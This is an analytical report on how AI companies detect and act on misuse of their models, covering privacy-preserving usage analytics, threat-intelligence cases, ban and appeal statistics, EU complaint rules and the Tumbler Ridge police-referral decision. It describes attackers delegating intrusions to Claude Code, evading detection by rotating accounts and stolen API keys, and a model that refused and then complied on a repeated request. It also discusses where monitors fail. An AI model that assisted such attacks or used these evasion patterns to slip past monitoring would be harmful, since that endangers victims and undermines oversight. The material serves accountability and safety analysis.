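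The noise removes a great deal of detail. The researchers measured what share of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in their own system's results. That share fell from 72 percent with the weakest privacy setting to 8 percent with the strongest, as the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting had a total ε of 4, not counting the choice of keywords. At that level, including a single conversation can make a result up to 55 times as likely. The guarantee is weaker for a person who has had fifty conversations, because it covers only one.

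*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports a test in which an attacker tried to tell whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. The attack had an AUC of 0.58 against the simplified Clio, which lacked Clio's final audit, and 0.53 against the differentially private system, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Neither system leaked much to this attack. The main advantage of the formal guarantee is that it also covers attacks nobody has tried yet.

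Google uses a related system in Recorder, a transcription app for its Pixel phones. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain that phones encrypt the transcripts of users who have agreed to share them. Only approved software inside isolated hardware can decrypt the transcripts. A small model there sorts them by topic, and Google receives noisy totals, with an ε of 1 for each user's data as a whole. Outsiders can inspect the published code and check that the hardware is running it. The system handles up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch, according to slides from a 2026 talk published by USENIX, a computing association. A service with 500 million conversations a day would need about 5,000 batches a day.

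Systems like these could replace Clio's research runs if companies accept coarser results, but not its safety runs. A differentially private result must stay nearly the same whether or not any one conversation is in the data, so investigators can't use it to decide which accounts to examine. They might learn that requests for shed keywords had tripled, but they would still need a tool that traces requests to accounts to separate the spammers from the shop owner in Leeds.

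## Investigating serious misuse: what the threat-intelligence reports show

An AI developer can learn from a cluster of suspicious accounts that a group exists, but usually not who runs it, who pays for it or what it does outside the developer's products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a threat-intelligence team that tries to find this out, and each company publishes reports on some of the cases. These reports describe individual cases in much more detail than the companies' other documents on monitoring, but they cover only misuse that the companies found and chose to write about.

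### From a lead to a ban

Anthropic's short web page *Threat Intelligence* divides the team's work into stages, beginning with detection. Leads come from automated tools, the company's enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Models probably contribute most at this stage, because they search traffic for suspect accounts.

Investigators then review the activity to work out what the user was doing and how. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Claude account used to write articles for about 70 news sites. The sites looked independent but used the same hosting, which let investigators connect them to the account and trace the operation to a French advertising agency. Anthropic can't see what happens to a text after it leaves Claude, so its investigators also have to search the web for published copies.

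Anthropic's description of this stage mentions only investigators, though they presumably also rely on model-written summaries of long agent sessions. Virtualization Review (2025) reported that OpenAI combines its own AI with human expertise to find misuse. The AI is meant to let a small team cover much more. For example, an investigator who has identified one account in a network could have a model look for others that behave the same way. OpenAI described ten cases in June 2025, three months after its previous report, but this doesn't show how much the AI helps, because the company may have investigated many others.

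The third stage is attribution, or working out who is behind the activity. Users often give clues by talking about themselves. Three Iranian propagandists reached Claude using foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, but repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group that asked ChatGPT to polish its internal work reports, and those reports revealed how the group tried to avoid discovery.

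A model can easily find such statements, but users may lie or boast, so investigators compare them with public records and technical data about the account. The conclusions vary in strength. Anthropic has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind one influence operation. It has only low confidence that a person who used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of the agency itself. Investigators used to treat technical skill as a clue that a government was involved. Anthropic no longer considers this clue reliable, because AI lets one person do work that once took a team.

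Anthropic then bans the accounts, but this can be too late to undo the harm. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on the customer's own computers with other AI models, so the ban ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not stop the system from working.

Finally, Anthropic uses what the investigators learned to strengthen its classifiers, policies and product safeguards, and shares some of it with others. For example, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic expected this person to come back, so it built automated detection based on how the accounts had behaved. An investigator's conclusion about one person can thus become a rule that software applies to every user, and if the rule is too broad, it will also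 flag people no investigator has considered.

Google can also start an investigation from the victim's side. The May issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, Google's research, and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that organizations hire after a break-in. A Mandiant investigator examines the victim's systems and may find traces of an AI tool, whichever company made it. The November issue of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) therefore covers the misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. An investigator who starts from conversations with Claude has to work from the user to possible victims.

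Google's investigations end in much the same way. According to SecurityBrief, Google stopped several of the campaigns described in its September issue by disabling accounts and other assets, and used the findings to improve its safeguards.

### Espionage, extortion and stolen keys

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 (GTG is short for Generative Threat Group). The attackers broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. They set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out many stages of the attack by itself, including deciding which data to take. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares the campaign with other cases.

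Anthropic disrupted the campaign and later gave the group a risk score of 100, the maximum. But the group had used only 30 of the techniques in a standard catalog of cyberattacks, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk users. The group was so dangerous because of how much of the operation it had handed over to the agent, and a monitor that counted suspicious techniques would have missed this.

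The September 2026 report describes another group of spies, GTG-20006. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). The spies targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defense companies. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

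Anthropic says it disrupted the operation, improved its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It doesn't say what first drew its attention to the group, when the misuse began or when it ended. The spies spent several days analyzing a stolen drone vision system, so they had access for at least that long.

The same report covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. While breaking into companies, they stole API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to an AI developer. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain.

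The keys came from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic's own systems. A thief with such a key uses computing at the customer's expense, and the requests appear to come from the customer. This makes detection harder, because the customer's ordinary traffic continues alongside the thief's, and enforcement harder, because banning the account would also cut off the customer. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the affiliates and contacted governments, companies and victims. It doesn't say how it found the affiliates, or whether Anthropic, the customer or the thieves ended the three weeks of activity.

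### An influence operation and a scam

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an influence operation that OpenAI named "No Bell". A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote articles about African politics that praised Russia and criticized Ukraine, Britain and the United States. News sites in several African countries published articles from the operation, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen.

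Following a lead from Meta, OpenAI's investigators found no record of Godsin in a Norwegian research database or the university's library. They did find 53 articles under Godsin's name, and a photograph of the supposed author that also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Meta banned the operation's Facebook pages, and OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account.

OpenAI placed the operation near the bottom of category four on a six-step scale of reach, because established news sites had carried the articles. It had little effect on social media. One Facebook page had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three others had almost none.

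A scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait" was probably run from Cambodia and targeted men in Indonesia. An AI chatbot posed as the receptionist of a dating service. Human scammers then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men for larger and larger payments. A few users told ChatGPT they were scam workers, including one who asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as their occupation.

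OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. It estimates that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but the estimate relies largely on what the scammers typed, which OpenAI couldn't verify. Scammers who report to a boss may exaggerate their results, and the messages cover only the part of the business that passed through ChatGPT.

Newer cases follow a similar pattern. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts connected with a scam operation in Poipet, also in Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. In October, it reported on a research center that Russian operatives appeared to run behind a false identity. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that the center's employees in Latin America apparently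 did honest research and did not know who they were working for.

As those employees show, an investigator who treats everyone connected with a front organization as part of the operation will accuse innocent people. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a similar problem with a think tank that Russian users promoted. Researchers whom the think tank presented as affiliates said the affiliation was false.

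### Where the leads came from

Anthropic says more about how it found influence operations than about how it found hacking cases. The September report describes nine influence operations. Anthropic found two through outside tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary company Wagner and the other from OpenAI. It attributes two more to "internal detections" and the other five to its own investigations.

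In seven of the nine cases, outsiders can't tell from these labels whether a person or a model noticed the problem first. An "internal investigation" may have begun with a classifier's flag, a cluster, or something an employee read in a newspaper.

| Case | Source of the lead | How long the misuse lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Russia-linked espionage, GTG-20006 | Not stated | At least several days |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Not stated | About three weeks with one stolen key |
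| Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic | Researchers who track Wagner | Not stated |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | OpenAI | Not stated |
| About 70 fake news sites run from France | Anthropic's investigations in the region | Probably at least eleven weeks |
| "No Bell" | Meta | Not stated |
| "Date Bait" | Not stated | Not stated |

Tips from other companies help because each company sees a different part of an operation. Meta could see Facebook pages posing as African news outlets, while OpenAI could see a user writing the articles. The Kenyan case began when OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after earlier misuse. Many of the groups behind these operations use several companies' models, so a ban by one company may send them to another unless the companies share what they know.

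### How long misuse goes unnoticed

To measure detection delay, an outsider would need to know when the misuse began, when the developer first flagged it, and when it banned the account. The time before the first flag depends mostly on the monitors. The time from the flag to the ban depends on how quickly people review the case and whether they delay the ban to find connected accounts, since a ban would alert the users.

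The published cases rarely include more than one of these dates, but some of the delays were clearly long. Besides the three weeks with a stolen key, the September report describes an activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The activist tracked 42 target organizations and got into at least 14. A sudden change in a customer's requests might have revealed the theft, but the activist switched between keys, which mixed the malicious requests with the ordinary traffic of several customers.

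The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One user had spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 28, 2025. Anthropic must therefore have removed that account at least two months after the vote.

Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination among the 70 news sites on September 11, 2025, when they published nearly identical articles within three minutes. It may have noticed this that day, in which case at least eleven weeks passed before it stopped the operation, or investigators may have found the evidence later. Either way, the sites stayed active long enough to publish at least 8,913 articles, though most of those Anthropic examined had attracted few readers.

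According to OpenAI's February report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterward became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

So the account was still open about two weeks after the refusal. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it had overlooked the account or was already watching it. The later messages revealed a much larger program of harassment against Chinese dissidents, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI would have learned far less if it had closed the account after the first request, though the targets might have preferred an earlier warning.

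A three-week investigation can't stop a fast attack, though investigators can still warn the victims afterward. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. CyberInsider reports a case from Google's September issue in which a criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large theft of login details in under six hours. Only an automatic check is likely to interrupt attacks that fast. Anthropic now has real-time safeguards on its most capable models that block requests for ransomware or mass data theft.

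### The 832 banned accounts

To go beyond individual cases, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had identified some of these accounts and investigators others. The researchers chose them from a larger group of banned accounts because enough was known about what the users had done.

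Anthropic summarized each account's activity and extracted the techniques that the summary mentioned. It then matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that security specialists use to describe attacks. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The counts omit any technique that a summary left out.

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors:

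risk = threat × vulnerability × impact.

Because the factors are multiplied, a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. An inexperienced user who accidentally produced a working, self-spreading attack program would score zero because there was no bad intent. Guru and colleagues add their components instead, so the model's contribution would still count. Their score therefore measures how much attention a case deserves rather than how likely an attack is to succeed.

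Most users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832, 574 (69 percent) used the model to develop tools, mainly malicious software. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it to move between computers inside a network they had entered. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Moving between computers was the best sign of high risk of any technique.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of techniques had a similarly weak correlation (0.27). Anthropic has since updated its classifiers and probes to look for the behavior of the highest-scoring users.

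The study's most striking result is that the share of accounts with a medium risk score or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could explain the whole increase. Suppose the mix of attackers stayed the same, and Anthropic was equally likely to catch risky and less risky accounts in the first half of the year. If it became two and a half times as likely to catch a risky account as a less risky one in the second half, the share of risky accounts among those banned would rise from 33.5 to about 56 percent. An improvement that large in six months may seem unlikely, but the selection of accounts could also have shifted, since it depended on how much Anthropic knew about each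 one.

The requests also changed. Observations of users exploring accounts on a system they had entered rose by 8.9 percent, and those of tool development fell by 12 percent. This fits the researchers' explanation, but it comes from the same selected accounts, so it isn't independent support. More dangerous use is still quite plausible, given how much the models improved that year, but the study can't separate a change in the attackers from a change in what Anthropic noticed.

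The same caution applies to its figure that 80 percent of the users had misused Claude Code. Agent sessions leave much longer records than chats, so choosing accounts with plenty of detail probably brought in more Claude Code users than a random sample of banned accounts would have. The 832 accounts are also very few compared with the millions that Anthropic bans in a year for all reasons.

### What selected cases can prove

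Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. This is a sensible way to choose warnings for other companies, but it means readers can't use the report to estimate how common any kind of misuse is or whether it is increasing. Martin notes that security experts mostly applauded the report but that it lacks broader figures on the scale of misuse.

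Companies can report only the operations they discover, so the bans that end nearly every case don't show that the monitoring works well. The nine reported influence operations could be nearly all of those that used Claude, or one in a hundred, and their descriptions would look the same.

Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period, apart from one case of distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic points to the extra safeguards on those models, which may well be the reason. But Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so attackers had less than three months to use it before the period ended. Some misuse may also have gone undetected.

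Commercial interests may also influence what a company publishes. A developer benefits from appearing vigilant, and stories about powerful attackers using its model advertise the model's power. Anthropic's account of distillation may be true, but it also accuses competitors of the kind of misuse that harms its business most. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarizes the accusation against seven Chinese laboratories. In the largest alleged case, operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and sent nearly three million requests on a peak day.

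Other parts of the reports deserve more trust, including some that are embarrassing to Anthropic. The company admits that Claude complied with a Chinese surveillance operation across many sessions without any safeguard intervening, and that in a related case Claude refused a request but complied when the user asked again. Anthropic would have left this out if it only wanted to advertise its monitoring.

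Outsiders can also check some of the evidence. Martin writes that Anthropic's report, unlike similar reports from OpenAI, includes indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses, which security teams can look for in their own records. Microsoft had published its own findings in July 2026 on one of GTG-20006's methods. The FBI had warned the public about another scam in OpenAI's February report, in which scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. Such evidence confirms that the operations existed, but not how or how soon the AI company found them.

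Outside tips could provide a rough measure of what the monitors miss. Suppose that a company's own systems find 100 influence operations in a year, that partners report 20, and that the systems had already found 15 of those 20. The systems then have an estimated recall of 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. The total number of operations would be about

100 × 20 ÷ 15 ≈ 133.

The company and its partners together know of 105, so about 28 would remain undiscovered.

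Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that partners and monitors find cases independently, which isn't quite true here. Both may easily find clumsy operations and miss careful ones, so the real number of missed cases would probably be higher than the estimate. But the estimate would be better than none, and a company would only have to record, for every tip, whether its own systems had already flagged the account.

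Companies may hesitate to publish an estimate of the cases they miss. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, complained that some press coverage would blame Claude for the attacks in the September report without mentioning that Anthropic had uncovered them. He warned that companies will stop sharing these cases unless someone rewards or requires it. An estimate of missed cases would attract even worse headlines, so a company is unlikely to volunteer one while its competitors publish nothing comparable.

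## Bans, appeals and what they reveal about errors

Monitoring can also fail by punishing people who have done nothing wrong. Every six months, Anthropic publishes some figures relevant to such errors: how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it reversed. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, the first period covered. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, the latest period.

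| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, but reversals grew 25-fold. If appeals had kept succeeding at the 2025 rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans in early 2026 instead of 42,000. The percentages are approximate because Anthropic may decide an appeal in a later period than the ban.

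### Whether people could have decided every ban

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day. Section 2 estimates that about 1,300 people could have spent five minutes on each ban, assuming 950,000 hours of work (11.4 million bans × 5 minutes ÷ 60) and 750 hours per reviewer over the half-year. In the previous half-year, about 160 people could have spent the same time on each ban. Five minutes is only enough to read a usage summary and glance at an interaction or two.

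It seems more likely that software closed most of the accounts, or that people decided on them in bulk, than that Anthropic hired that many reviewers. An investigator who concludes that one spam operation runs 300 accounts can ban all of them with a single decision. If the average decision covered 50 accounts and took an hour, about 300 people could have handled all 11.4 million. Each ban would then be a human decision in some sense, although nobody would have looked closely at most of the accounts.

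Anthropic's half-yearly figures don't separate bans decided by a person from bans carried out by software alone. When it described its monitoring of computer use in 2025, the company said a reviewer confirmed each violation before it banned anyone. The figures make it doubtful that this rule covers all bans today.

Reviewing appeals takes much less work. At 15 minutes each, about 130 people could have reviewed all 398,000. A developer with limited staff could therefore have software issue bans and people review appeals. But then no person would review the roughly 96% of bans that aren't appealed.

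### The jump in 2026

Anthropic doesn't explain why bans rose so sharply. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, points out that the company also gives no full breakdown of the reasons for its bans.

Part of the rise in bans must come from growth. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, and it issued about 16.5 times as many bans. The number of accounts probably grew more slowly than revenue, because a large part of the revenue comes from businesses that each spend a great deal. If accounts had grown as fast as revenue, that growth would explain most of the rise in bans.

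The stated grounds for a ban have also become broader. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described its enforcement as a response to violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added breaches of its terms of service and use from regions where it doesn't offer Claude. The broader wording can't be the whole explanation, since it already accompanied the figure of 1.45 million for late 2025, but Anthropic may have started to enforce the regional rule more strictly afterward.

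Better detection is another possible explanation. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing mentions an expansion of its systems for finding and restricting violators, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) dates that expansion to August and September, too late to affect the figures for January to June.

The filing also warns that banned users may return with new accounts. A person banned ten times is counted ten times, so the 11.4 million accounts could belong to far fewer people. Software can also register thousands of accounts. This seems the most likely cause of such a steep rise, but Anthropic has published nothing that would confirm it.

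Not all violators used throwaway accounts, though. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it limited or ended their access. The estimate covers only the violators it has found so far. The company expects the share to shrink, and warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to avoid banning customers who follow its rules, but also to delay banning those who break them.

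### Why reversed bans are a poor measure of error

The 42,000 reversals aren't enough to work out how many accounts Anthropic wrongly banned. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, the error rate was 42,000 out of 11.4 million banned accounts, or 0.4 percent. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, it was 10.6 percent, or about 1.2 million accounts.

The true figure is probably well below the higher one, because an innocent user has more reason to appeal than a spammer, who can open a new account more quickly. But that still leaves a wide range, in which error rates of 1 percent and 5 percent are both believable. If 1 percent of the bans were wrong, 114,000 accounts were wrongly banned, and 37 percent of those users appealed and won. If 5 percent were wrong, 570,000 accounts were wrongly banned, and only 7 percent of those users appealed and won.

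An unsuccessful appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right, because the company is reviewing its own decision, perhaps with the same evidence. A developer would reverse no bans if it never made a mistake or if it ignored every appeal. The low success rate of appeals to Anthropic could mean that nine in ten of the people who appealed had broken the rules, though 新智元 treats it as a sign that the company would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than miss one offender.

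For the same reason, the rise from 3.3 to 10.6 percent may mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake, or that its reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes. A single faulty rule could also have caused most of the rise if it wrongly banned about 29,000 people who then appealed.

Many of these errors may be unrelated to the classifiers that read conversations. Anthropic's help page lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service. An error about someone's location is little evidence of how well a model recognizes a request for a weapon. 新智元 mentions a user whose account Anthropic closed 15 minutes after registration, before they had sent any messages. If the story is accurate, the closure can't have resulted from a model misjudging what the user wrote.

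Anthropic could measure its error rate much better by having reviewers examine a random sample of bans without knowing the outcome of any appeal. A sample of 3,000 would take 250 hours at five minutes each. If the reviewers judged 3 percent of the bans to be wrong, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. The sample would include people who never appealed, and Anthropic could report the error rate separately for each reason for banning.

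### Users who say they were wrongly banned

OpenAI has acknowledged at least one mass suspension made in error. On June 5, 2026, it suspended an unknown number of users and restored their access after two hours and 42 minutes, according to a copy of its status notice in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). The notice classified the incident as minor.

The correction didn't help people whose bans had another cause. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI support first told a user that the accounts affected by the mass suspension had been restored. After receiving the user's case number, support said that OpenAI had banned this account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialized team had reviewed the case manually. Outsiders can't tell whether the team was right. Once OpenAI knew that its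 software had failed, it could restore everyone affected at once, but this user had to persuade the company that a single decision was wrong.

In November, ChatGPT users on Reddit and in Chinese developer communities reported another wave of bans, some on $200-a-month accounts. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), a Chinese business report, says that the system identified accounts in batches and that nobody reviewed them individually. This description is based largely on users' reports, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. The bans mainly affected accounts that had been registered in bulk, shared a payment card or device, or resold access. Some users said they had followed the rules and were banned only because the system had linked their accounts to banned ones.

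OpenAI's support account replied that it couldn't handle individual appeals on a public forum, and told users to follow the link in their ban notice or use the official form. It didn't explain the bans. Some complaints may well come from people who were reselling access and are unlikely to admit it. But families and small companies also commonly share cards and devices, so a rule based on sharing will catch some innocent users.

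Banning a whole organization can affect members who did nothing to cause the ban. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* (April 2026), alpinisme described how Anthropic suspended the Claude accounts of about 70 employees at an agricultural technology company. Each employee received an individual notice, so the writer first searched their own recent activity for a reason. The company's administrators had received no warning either, and they were still waiting for an answer more than a day after filling in the appeal form. Anthropic's help page now describes a separate notice for members of a paused organization, with a button to request a review.

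Publicity may speed up the reversal of a ban. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post that draws on reporting by TechCrunch, describes a company whose dozens of employees regained access after about 15 hours. It also reports that Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents, for "suspicious" activity. Anthropic reversed that decision within hours, once the case had become widely known. One of its engineers said that using OpenClaw had not led to any bans, but this doesn't explain why Steinberger was suspended.

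新智元 describes a less prominent user, a developer who lost a paid Claude account on October 3 and appealed. Anthropic replied that the account had violated its usage policy but didn't say which part, and after a second appeal it called the decision final. Users who don't know what they are supposed to have done can't offer evidence against it.

Users also dispute bans made under the regional rule. Amir6, in *None-US Claude users*, reports losing an account in June after more than two years as a customer. Anthropic's email cited "suspicious signals" that the user might be in an unsupported country, and the company refunded the subscription and unused credits. A user given that reason could at least respond with proof of address.

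All of these accounts come from one side, and people who deserved their bans also complain. The companies' reversals show that some bans were mistaken, but the accounts can't show how many. Anthropic lets banned users of its consumer plans log in to export their data, though it may restrict what they can export after some violations. It also warns that replies to appeals are taking longer than usual.

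### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's main transparency page gives no totals for bans or appeals, so it has no figure to compare with Anthropic's 11.4 million. According to OpenAI's European transparency report for 2024, trained staff typically judged individual violations. An automated system then recorded each account's violations, sent warnings, and could close the account if the violations continued.

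Under this arrangement, a person may have judged every violation that led to a ban without anyone having decided on the ban itself. This protects users better than a ban based only on a classifier's score. But a reviewer may not know that the message they are judging could close the account, and three doubtful judgments can lead to the same ban as three clear ones.

The report discusses accuracy and possible error but gives no error rate for bans. In-house experts regularly reviewed the staff's work. A new version of OpenAI's moderation classifier scored 42 percent better than its predecessor in an internal test, but without the earlier version's score, readers can't work out how often the classifier was wrong.

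OpenAI also closes accounts for reasons unrelated to misuse. In Italy, for example, it gives users 60 days to complete an age check and disables their accounts if they don't. If the company did publish a total, it would have to count such cases separately to show how many accounts it closed for misuse.

### The European rule on complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act lets software make the first decision, but Article 20(6) requires online platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. A platform may therefore use a model to sort complaints, summarize the evidence and even recommend an answer, as long as staff supervise the decision. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for the review or require the reviewer to consider the case from scratch, so someone who approved a model's recommendation every ten seconds might comply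 with its wording but would hardly serve its purpose.

The rule also covers only part of an AI product. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request. A shared link or an entry in a public catalog fits that description better than a private chat. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) therefore applies to only some features of Claude.ai, so someone Anthropic bans over a private conversation may not be entitled to this kind of review.

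OpenAI's promises about appeals in general have become vaguer. Its report for 2024 said that a human agent reviews appeals against account closures. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may reassess" its decision. OpenAI's page about British law says the company aims to finish reviewing appeals and complaints within ten business days, or longer for complex reports.

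The Act also requires companies to report each year on their moderation, including their use of automated tools and indicators of those tools' accuracy. The European Commission introduced a standard template so that outsiders can compare companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each published their figures in spreadsheets, with a short accompanying document. Neither document gives the number of moderators, the share of automated decisions or an error rate. Anthropic's document states that Claude-based classifiers power both its detection and its enforcement, which is consistent with software carrying out many of the bans. It doesn't state how often a person confirms them.

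The suspension figures in OpenAI's spreadsheet may overstate the number of bans. According to the accompanying letter, OpenAI records warnings under suspensions of service and counts each action separately if it took several over the same piece of content. A user who received two warnings and then lost the account could appear three times.

OpenAI's reports on staffing could become more detailed for ChatGPT's search function. The EU can designate services with more than 45 million monthly users there as "very large", and these must then report how many moderators they have for each language. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of 185.6 million monthly EU users for the search function over the six months to September 2026, about four times the threshold.

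Some social media users can appeal to an outside body, the Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which hears complaints about Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and three other services. In roughly its first 1,500 decisions, it sided with the user more than three-quarters of the time, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. Some of those users won by default, and people with weak cases probably seldom go that far, so the figure doesn't show that three-quarters of bans are wrong. The contrast with Anthropic's 10.6 percent shows how much a success rate depends on who hears the appeals and which cases reach them.

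### Child-safety reports

Anthropic gives less detail about its bans than about its reports of suspected child sexual abuse. It sent 15,079 of these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026.

| How Anthropic detected the case | Reports | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the hash of a known image | 12,614 | 83.7% |
| Classifier for new images | 2,018 | 13.4% |
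| Other, such as grooming or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1.3% |

The three categories add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports that Anthropic doesn't explain.

The classifier risks making errors because it has to judge pictures that nobody has confirmed as abuse. A mistake could expose a parent to an investigation over an innocent photograph. In its 2024 report, OpenAI said that a human moderator reviewed whatever its image classifiers identified, and that it reported a picture only if the moderator found it illegal. This is one of the clearest commitments to a human decision that either company has published, and the cases are few enough for people to review.

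Anthropic's reports have risen even faster than its bans. It reported 421 pieces of content in late 2024, 613 in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025. The 2026 figure counts reports rather than pieces of content, so it isn't exactly comparable. Anthropic mentioned only hash matching in its account of early 2025 and had added classifiers by the next one. However, the classifier for new images can explain only a small part of the 2026 total. In 2026, hash matches alone were about twenty times as numerous as all the items reported a year earlier. More people were using Claude, and Anthropic may also have checked more of their uploads or compared them with larger databases.

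OpenAI sent more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the same six months. OpenAI's reports contained 126,226 pieces of content, or about one per report, but its summary doesn't separate hash matches from classifier findings. ChatGPT's much larger audience could explain the difference in the number of reports, so the totals don't show which company detects a larger share of the abuse.

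## Deciding when to tell the police: the Tumbler Ridge case

Banning an account doesn't protect anyone its user intends to hurt. If a conversation suggests that a user may attack somebody, the developer also has to decide whether to tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to tell the police about a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

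### From the flag to the shooting

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. O'Leary wrote that an automated system detected the user's account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

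Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who come back, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then told the police about it.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). About 25 other people were injured.

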